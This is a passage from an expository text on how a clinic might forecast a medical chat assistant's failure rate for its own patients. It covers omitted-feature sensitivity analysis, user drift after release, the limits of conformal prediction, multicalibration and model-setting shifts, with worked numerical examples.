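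The clinic's evaluator could gauge how much an unrecorded feature might matter by leaving out a recorded one. Leaving out whether users write in a second language lowers the forecast from 9.0% to 4.2%, which corresponds to a value of 0.22 for $\rho\,C_Y\,C_D$. Leaving out topic instead gives 0.21. If an unrecorded third feature were as strong as either, the true rate could be as high as about 24%, or about 13% if the feature were a quarter as strong. Topic and language are probably among the strongest features, since the evaluator chose them for that reason, but the evaluator would need patients' graded conversations to learn how much weaker the next one is.

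Lin and colleagues tested the usual adjustment on mathematics problems. Their source was MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems that GPT-4.1 had probably seen in training. Their targets were two sets of altered problems, one with different surface details, such as the numbers, and the other requiring different reasoning. They described the problems with six tools, from simple word lists to GPT-4.1 itself, and used the doubly robust method to predict GPT-4.1's performance on each target.

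The prediction was too optimistic for both sets, and more so for the problems that needed new reasoning. Most of the tools did not detect that those problems were different. Their average squared weights were close to 1, the value when the source and target look identical, so an evaluator who checked only the weights would have concluded that the match was excellent. GPT-4.1's own description of the problems captured much more of the difference and required the smallest allowance for omitted features.

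When the researchers increased the assumed strength of the omitted features, the worst-case bound eventually reached the true performance. A suitable value therefore existed, but they found it by looking at the true results, which the clinic will not have in advance. The experiment did not test whether a value benchmarked beforehand would have been large enough.

There is also no standard value to use. In other experiments, Lin and colleagues trained models to do well under the worst-case bound. The best value of $\rho\,C_Y\,C_D$ was around 0.8 for judging the emotional tone of sentences and 0.06 for detecting hate speech. Higher values made the bound more pessimistic and the models worse. The bound also assumes that the source contains every combination of recorded and omitted features found in the target, so it cannot cover the clinic's photographs.

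### Users who change or arrive after release

Some differences arise only after the evaluator has collected the data. Releasing an assistant can change how people write to it and attract people who would never have written to a nurse. If only the mix of cells changes, new weights will correct the forecast. But if newcomers ask harder questions within the same cell, the failure rate in that cell changes, and the transport assumption no longer holds.

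In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) measured both kinds of change among users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They followed 11,905 people for up to six months in 2024 and compared them with a daily sample of all conversations. Across the whole service, messages per conversation and the length of users' sentences each grew by about half. Simple factual queries fell from 62% of conversations to 49%, and requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%.

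Individual users' sentences became only 6% to 10% longer, while the changes across the whole service were about three times as large. Most of the shift came from new users, who behaved differently from earlier users from the start. The data come from one product two years ago, and averages could hide people who changed in opposite directions. Still, a forecast based on a service's first users could be wrong about the service six months later, even if it was right about those users.

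A study of chat logs, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), also found that people settle into habits quickly. After a few sessions, they use only two to four ways of phrasing their requests, although what they ask for continues to vary. But in *Tailored to you* (2026), participants felt closer to a chatbot and volunteered more information about themselves over successive sessions, though the study does not establish that one change caused the other. A patient at the clinic might likewise mention a pregnancy in the sixth week but not in the first, and a short trial would miss any effect on the failure rate.

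In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared groups of users within WildChat, a public collection of chats. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity was 0.96 between random samples of messages, 0.54 between messages from different periods, 0.61 between groups that differed in when they joined or how much they wrote, and 0.05 between different regions. The researchers also trained small models on one group's conversations and compared them with models trained on a second group's, testing both on the second group's conversations.

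| Difference between training and test users | Lost to the matched model | Beat the matched model |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 44% | 37% |
| Joining date or volume of use | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 88% | 1% |

These are shares of head-to-head comparisons judged by GPT-4o. A model can lose a comparison by giving only a slightly worse answer, so the paper's headline "73% average loss" does not mean that quality fell by 73%. The rows may also differ partly because of the study's design, since the two models in the comparison of periods were trained on some of the same months, while those in the other two comparisons were trained on separate groups. Heavy users also reuse templates, so the training data for a model built on their messages may have included near-copies of the test questions. The similarity scores are stronger evidence that one group's messages are a poor substitute for another's.

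Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users most resemble Copilot's heaviest users. Even among WildChat's least active users, 14.5% of conversations concerned programming, compared with 5.1% among the equivalent Copilot users. Health conversations taken from WildChat may therefore come from people who are unusually practised at writing prompts.

The clinic can treat future newcomers as missing cases. If they account for 30% of next year's conversations and the other conversations still fail at 9.0%, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 6.3%, if no newcomer conversations fail, to 36.3%, if they all do. If 20% of them fail, the overall rate will be 12.3%, with no change in the assistant or the existing patients. The clinic can narrow this range after release by recording when each patient first used the app and grading a random sample of newcomers' conversations every month.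 With 50 a month, it could tell after four months whether their failure rate was nearer 9% or 20%.

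## Why no method can guarantee accuracy for every subgroup

Suppose the clinic's records include every feature that matters, the benchmark contains every kind of conversation its patients will have, and nothing changes after release. The clinic might then ask for a guarantee of accuracy for every group of patients, including groups nobody has thought to check. Statisticians have proved that such a guarantee is either impossible or too demanding to be useful, unless the evaluator assumes something about how outcomes vary from case to case.

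### Conformal prediction

The proofs grew out of work on *conformal prediction*, a method that puts a range around each of a model's predictions and guarantees how often the range will contain the true value. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple version. Suppose clinicians score the assistant's answers from 0 to 100, and a statistical model predicts those scores. The evaluator sets aside 99 scored conversations that weren't used to build the model, measures how far each prediction missed, and finds the 90th smallest miss, say 12 points. The range for the next conversation is the model's prediction plus or minus 12 points. If that conversation comes from the same source as the 99, its miss is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 misses, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger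 than 12 points. This is true however bad the model is and however the scores are distributed.

But the 90% is an average over all conversations. Barber and colleagues point out that a doctor's 95% predictions could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for everyone else. On the benchmark, the ranges could miss in every health conversation with a second-language writer. Those conversations are only 1% of the total, so 90.9% coverage in the rest would still give 90% overall.

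### The price of covering every subset

Ideally, the ranges would have 90% coverage for every exact description of a case. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions. When descriptions are so detailed that no two cases share one, the data never include a case exactly like the new one, so they cannot rule out an unusual result for that description. A method that allows for every possibility must give ranges whose average length is infinite if scores are unbounded, or at least 90 points if scores run from 0 to 100. An evaluator could meet the guarantee with an average length of 90 points without any data, by reporting "0 to 100" nine times in ten and an empty range otherwise, much like Basu's evaluator who had graded no conversations.

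Barber and colleagues therefore considered a weaker demand, that the miss rate be at most $\alpha$ in every subset that holds at least a share $\delta$ of all cases. An evaluator can always meet this demand by being stricter overall. Even if every miss fell in one such subset,

$$\text{miss rate in the subset} \;\le\; \frac{\text{overall miss rate}}{\delta}$$

so an overall miss rate of $\alpha\delta$ is low enough. To guarantee 90% coverage on every subset that holds 5% of cases, the overall miss rate must be 10% × 5% = 0.5%, which means 99.5% coverage overall. Barber and colleagues proved that no assumption-free method can do substantially better than this crude solution. If prediction errors follow a bell curve, ranges with 99.5% coverage are about 1.7 times as wide as ranges with 90%. For subsets as small as 1% of cases, the requirement rises to 99.9% and the ranges are twice as wide.

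The requirement is so demanding because it applies to every subset of cases, including groups of patients with nothing in common. (Buehler's recognizable subsets, by contrast, were sets of possible samples.) A patient cares whether predictions are accurate for people like her, and Barber and colleagues accept that guarantees for a restricted list of groups may be enough in practice.

### What this means for a failure rate

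Ranges for individual outcomes are of little use when the outcome is only pass or fail. Someone who predicted "pass" every time would be correct on 98% of the benchmark's conversations but would not help the clinic, which wants to know the probability of failure. In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) asks whether a method can give a confidence interval for that probability without assumptions.

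Suppose a method reports, for each new conversation, an interval for the probability that a conversation with those features fails. The interval must contain the true probability at least 95% of the time, averaged over new conversations, whatever the distribution. Barber proves that such intervals stay wide even with unlimited data. To see why, compare a world where every conversation has a 2% chance of failure with one where 2% of conversations are certain to fail and the rest are certain to pass, with no visible pattern. If no two conversations have the same features, the evaluator sees only one outcome for each set of features, and the data look the same in both worlds. The intervals have to be valid in both, so they must usually extend to 0% or 100%.

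If every conversation has the same failure probability $t$, and a share $a$ of the intervals may miss, the average width is at least

$$\frac{t}{2a}\;\text{ if } t \le a, \qquad 1-\frac{a}{2t}\;\text{ if } a < t \le \tfrac12$$

(for $a$ below one-half). For 95% intervals, $a$ is 0.05, so a constant failure rate of 2% requires an average width of at least 20 percentage points, a rate of 5% at least 50, and a rate of 15% at least 83. The formula does not depend on the number of graded conversations, so even ten million would not reduce these minimum widths.

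Under the theorem, a method that must work for every distribution cannot give narrow intervals for the failure probability of an individual conversation whose description no other conversation shares. This limit does not apply to averages, such as the average failure rate of a cell or the clinic's overall forecast. The interval of 8% to 22% for health questions from second-language writers is for a cell's average, and more conversations from that cell would narrow it.

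For the patient with the rash, however, the cell's average failure rate may differ from her own. Half of the conversations in her cell might have a 5% chance of failure and the other half a 25% chance, so the average of 15% would be ten percentage points too high or too low for every conversation. Barber calls this variation within groups "blur". An evaluator can reduce it by assuming that similar conversations have similar failure rates, or by using a model such as partial pooling, but the resulting interval is only as trustworthy as that assumption or model.

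Evaluators of chat assistants can also get around this limit in a way that medicine can't, by observing repeated outcomes for the same case. A patient has one heart attack or none, but an evaluator can send the same message to an assistant a hundred times and grade every answer. The evaluator can then tell the two worlds apart, because in one of them a message that fails once always fails. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, note that repeated outcomes for the same case can make stronger guarantees possible. But grading a hundred answers per message is expensive, and the clinic would need clinicians to do it.

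### Groups named in advance

An evaluator who can list the important groups beforehand gets much better guarantees. If the groups do not overlap, running conformal prediction separately in each one is enough. But groups can overlap. The patient with the rash is a second-language writer, asks about health and is over 60, and the clinic may want a guarantee for each of those groups.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, developed a method for overlapping groups. Let $\mathbf{1}$ be 1 if the range contains the outcome and 0 if it does not. Coverage is 90% for every exact description if and only if

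$$E\big[f(X)\,(\mathbf{1} - 0.9)\big] = 0$$

for every function $f$ of the features $X$. If $f$ is always 1, the equation says only that overall coverage is 90%. If $f$ is 1 for people over 60 and 0 for everyone else, it says that coverage is 90% among people over 60. Gibbs and colleagues require the equation to hold for a chosen set of functions, such as one for each listed group and all their weighted sums. The width of each range then depends on which groups the case belongs to.

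One version of the method involves some deliberate randomness and gives exactly 90% coverage in every listed group. The version without randomness can give too much coverage. With $K$ groups and $n$ cases, coverage in a group that holds a share $P(G)$ of the population lies between 90% and

$$90\% + \frac{K}{(n+1)\,P(G)}$$

With 20 groups and 10,000 conversations, coverage is between 90% and 92% in a group that contains 10% of cases. In a group that contains 1%, such as the clinic's most important cell, coverage could be anywhere from 90% to 100% under the formula, so the group's ranges could be much wider than necessary.

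The method's guarantee also holds for any population that mixes the listed groups in new proportions. If the evaluator lists the four cells, the ranges keep their 90% coverage when the clinic's mix of cells differs from the benchmark's, and the evaluator does not need to know the clinic's mix. The transport assumption must still hold within each cell.

The list of groups can be very long, or even infinite, if the groups are simple enough. Barber and colleagues measure simplicity with the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points from which the listed groups can pick out every possible combination. If each group consists of the cases within some distance of a central case, the VC dimension is $d + 1$, where $d$ is the number of numerical features. Useful ranges are possible when the VC dimension is small relative to the amount of data. If the groups can split almost every set of $2n + 2$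 points in every possible way, where $n$ is the sample size, then ranges under a slightly stronger form of the guarantee are as wide as those for arbitrary subsets.

Lee and Ren instead give up on protecting every group and protect most of them. Suppose we pick a neighbourhood of similar cases at random and call its miss rate $\bar\alpha$. Their method keeps the average of $\bar\alpha^2$ at or below $\alpha^2$. It relies on the fact that the square of a miss rate is the probability that two independent cases both miss. The method draws many random neighbourhoods, checks a pair of cases against each, and widens the ranges until double misses are rare enough. More generally, controlling the average of the $k$th power gives

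$$P(\bar\alpha \ge \varepsilon) \le \left(\frac{\alpha}{\varepsilon}\right)^k$$

With a target miss rate of 10%, at most 25% of neighbourhoods can have a miss rate of 20% or more when $k$ is 2, and at most 12.5% when $k$ is 3. Controlling only the plain average would give a limit of 50%. The lower limits help, but the clinic's elderly patients could still be in the neighbourhoods with high miss rates, and the guarantee does not identify which neighbourhoods those are.

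### Groups chosen after seeing the results

Naming groups in advance matters just as much for ordinary failure rates. Suppose an evaluator sorts 10,000 conversations into 200 groups of 50, and the assistant's true failure rate is 2% in every group. The average group has one failure, but in 88% of such evaluations the worst group has four or five, an observed failure rate of 8% or 10%. The exact 95% interval for five failures in 50 runs from 3% to 22%, and the interval for four starts just above 2%. Either interval would be valid for a group chosen beforehand, but both exclude the true rate because the evaluator picked the group for its failures.

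The simplest remedy is to write down the groups before grading anything. A clinic that names pregnant patients and people over 70 in advance can rely on each group's interval as stated, apart from the small extra risk of error from having several groups.

An evaluator can use half of the data to find suspicious groups and the other half to measure their failure rates. Barber proposes the same division for intervals based on groups that come from the data. In the example, the worst group in the first half will typically have a failure rate of about 2% in the second, because the second half wasn't used to choose it. But each half has only 25 conversations per group. Even a group with no failures in 25 conversations would have an upper limit of 11%, so it is usually better to collect several hundred new conversations from the one or two groups that look worst.

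The third option is to use all the data and demand stronger evidence. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% across 200 groups, the evaluator can flag a group only if a failure count at least that high would have a probability below 5%/200, or 0.025%, at a true rate of 2%. Six failures in 50 don't quite meet this threshold, so a group needs at least seven, an observed rate of 14%. This stricter test can miss real problems, since a group with a true failure rate of 15% would reach seven failures only 64% of the time. Partial pooling is a gentler correction.

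### One predictor for many populations

A company that supplies the same assistant to fifty clinics would have to estimate a separate set of weights for each clinic. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) shows how to avoid this with a single predictor built only from source data. Each clinic applies the predictor to its own ungraded messages and averages the predictions.

The predictor has to be *multicalibrated*, meaning that it is unbiased on a large collection of groups at once. In the form that Kim and colleagues use, which many writers call multiaccuracy, the predicted failure probability $\tilde p(X)$ must satisfy

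$$\Big|\,E_{\text{source}}\big[c(X)\,(Y - \tilde p(X))\big]\,\Big| \le \alpha$$

for every function $c$ in a chosen collection. The algorithm searches for a function on which the predictions are off, corrects them there, and repeats until it finds none, much like the procedure for reconciling two predictors.

The link to new populations is short enough to write down. If the transport assumption holds, and $\omega(X)$ is the importance weight that turns the source population into the target, the error of the forecast for the target is

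$$E_{\text{target}}\big[Y - \tilde p(X)\big] = E_{\text{source}}\big[\omega(X)\,(Y - \tilde p(X))\big]$$

The right side has the same form as the multicalibration condition. If the weights are in the collection, the error is at most $\alpha$, even though nobody calculated them or knew the population in advance. Otherwise, Kim and colleagues prove that the forecast is almost as good as one that uses the best weights from a chosen family.

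The choice of collection is therefore critical. Suppose the supplier checks its predictor on all conversations, on health questions and on second-language writers, but not on health questions from second-language writers. A predictor that adds one effect for topic and one for language can pass all three checks exactly:

| Cell | Observed failure rate | Prediction | Clinic's share |
|---|---|---|---|
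| Other topics, fluent writers | 1% | 0.9% | 10% |
| Other topics, second-language writers | 2% | 2.8% | 20% |
| Health, fluent writers | 5% | 5.4% | 20% |
| Health, second-language writers | 15% | 7.3% | 50% |

On the benchmark, its predictions have the correct averages of 2.0% overall, 5.5% for health and 3.2% for second-language writers. But it forecasts 5.4% for the clinic, where the true rate is 9.0%. No combination of the three checks reproduces the clinic's weights, which are 50 for the last cell but only 2 and 1.05 for the cells that share one feature with it. Adding the last cell to the collection would fix the forecast.

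*HappyMap* (2023) extends the approach from averages to predictions and uncertainty ranges for populations not seen in training. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) cites studies in which multicalibrated predictors matched or outperformed reweighting, both overall and within subgroups. The main advantage for a small clinic is that it would need neither graded conversations nor a statistician to estimate weights. A multicalibrated predictor still depends on the transport assumption, and the only data it has on the clinic's critical cell are the 100 conversations in the benchmark.

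### When the settings change

All these guarantees assume that nothing about the system has changed since calibration. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested the effect of changing the settings used to run a model while keeping the questions and the trained model the same. They varied *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and *temperature*, which controls how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible answers. Three levels of precision and four temperatures gave 12 configurations.

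The study used eight small models on four sets of multiple-choice or classification questions. For each question, conformal prediction produced a set of candidate answers that should contain the right one 90% of the time. With the deployed model fixed at the lowest precision and the lowest temperature, average coverage across the eight models was as follows:

| Questions | Calibrated with the same settings | Calibrated with other settings, average | Calibrated with other settings, worst case |
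|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (classifying texts) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On the fourth set, which concerns actions on a mobile phone, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. The large losses probably occurred because a low temperature concentrates almost all the probability on one answer. A right answer that the model did not favour then falls below a cut-off calibrated when the probabilities were more even.

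The table includes the deployment temperature at which the problem was greatest. Across all four deployment temperatures, coverage on MMLU-Pro with mismatched settings averaged 84.2%, with a worst case of 71.9%. Doula and Mühlhäuser could not predict which changes would do harm, and some mismatches raised coverage. The models were small and the answers came from fixed lists, so the figures are weak evidence about free-form medical advice from a large model.

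Calibrating on mixed data from all 12 configurations still gave coverage of only 68.6% on MMLU-Pro. Calibrating separately for each configuration and using the most cautious cut-off restored 90% coverage in nearly all cases, but produced larger sets of candidate answers. If the clinic's supplier switched to a compressed model to save money, the guarantee could become invalid overnight, even with the same patients asking the same questions, so the clinic should ask for notice of such changes.

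### When finer matching keeps helping

The impossibility results apply to assumption-free methods. With strong enough assumptions, matching on more features can keep improving predictions almost without limit. Li and Meng (2020) work out when this happens, in *A Multi-resolution Theory for Approximating Infinite-p-Zero-n*. The title refers to a person with infinitely many features (infinite $p$) and therefore no exact matches in the data (zero $n$).

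They split the average error of a prediction that uses the first $R$ features, with $n$ cases to learn from, into three parts:

$$\text{prediction error} = \tau^2 + A(R) + \varepsilon(R, n)$$

The *ultimate risk* $\tau^2$ is the error that would remain with every feature and unlimited data. The *resolution bias* $A(R)$ comes from ignoring features after the first $R$. The *estimation error* $\varepsilon(R,n)$ comes from limited data. Using more features lowers the resolution bias and normally raises the estimation error, which is the relevance–robustness trade-off again.

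How well the best compromise works depends on how quickly the remaining features become unimportant. Each added yes-or-no feature doubles the number of cells, so the estimation error grows exponentially. If the resolution bias falls only in proportion to $1/R$, then even with the best choice of $R$, the avoidable part of the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\log n$. Increasing the sample from 10,000 cases to 100 million would only halve it. Li and Meng consider this rate too slow to be useful for individual predictions.

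The picture changes if the ultimate risk is zero, so that the features together determine the outcome completely. For ordinary linear regression with bell-shaped features, Li and Meng derive the average squared error exactly:

$$\big[\tau^2 + A(R)\big]\cdot\frac{(n+1)(n-2)}{n(n-R-2)}$$

The fraction grows rapidly as the number of features approaches the number of cases, which is why statisticians usually warn against using so many. But if $\tau^2$ is zero and $A(R)$ falls fast enough, the product can keep shrinking. With 100 cases and $A(R) = e^{-0.1R}$, the errors are:

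| Features used | Error if $\tau^2$ = 0 | Error if $\tau^2$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 0.031 | 0.20 |
| 88 | 0.0015 | 0.99 |
| 97 | 0.0061 | 9.9 |

If the features determine the outcome, it is best to use 88 of the 97 features that the formula allows. If the outcome is still slightly random given the features, it is best to use about 40, and using 88 makes the error five times as large.

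Li and Meng find similar behaviour when the evaluator sorts cases into cells by yes-or-no features. If a new case has no exact match, their method uses the cases that match it on as many features as possible, taken in order. The evaluator can then keep matching on more features indefinitely, provided that each one removes more than half of the remaining error. The order of the features also matters, because when importance falls this quickly, an evaluator who leaves out more than a fixed number of the important ones can lose the benefit.

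These conditions are demanding, since the features must determine the outcome, the prediction model must have the right form, and a few of the features must have most of the influence on it. Li and Meng add that no data could prove that the ultimate risk is zero. They do not think their result refutes the usual trade-off between bias and variance, because when there is no variance, the best trade-off is to concentrate on bias.

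Their results are about prediction in general and are supported by simulations, but the researchers did not study evaluations of language models. A chat assistant that samples its answers at random is unlikely to meet the first condition, because the same message can get a safe answer on one attempt and a dangerous one on another, as happened when Angell and colleagues sampled answers repeatedly. For such an assistant, some uncertainty about a single conversation would remain even if the clinic could match on everything about the patient.
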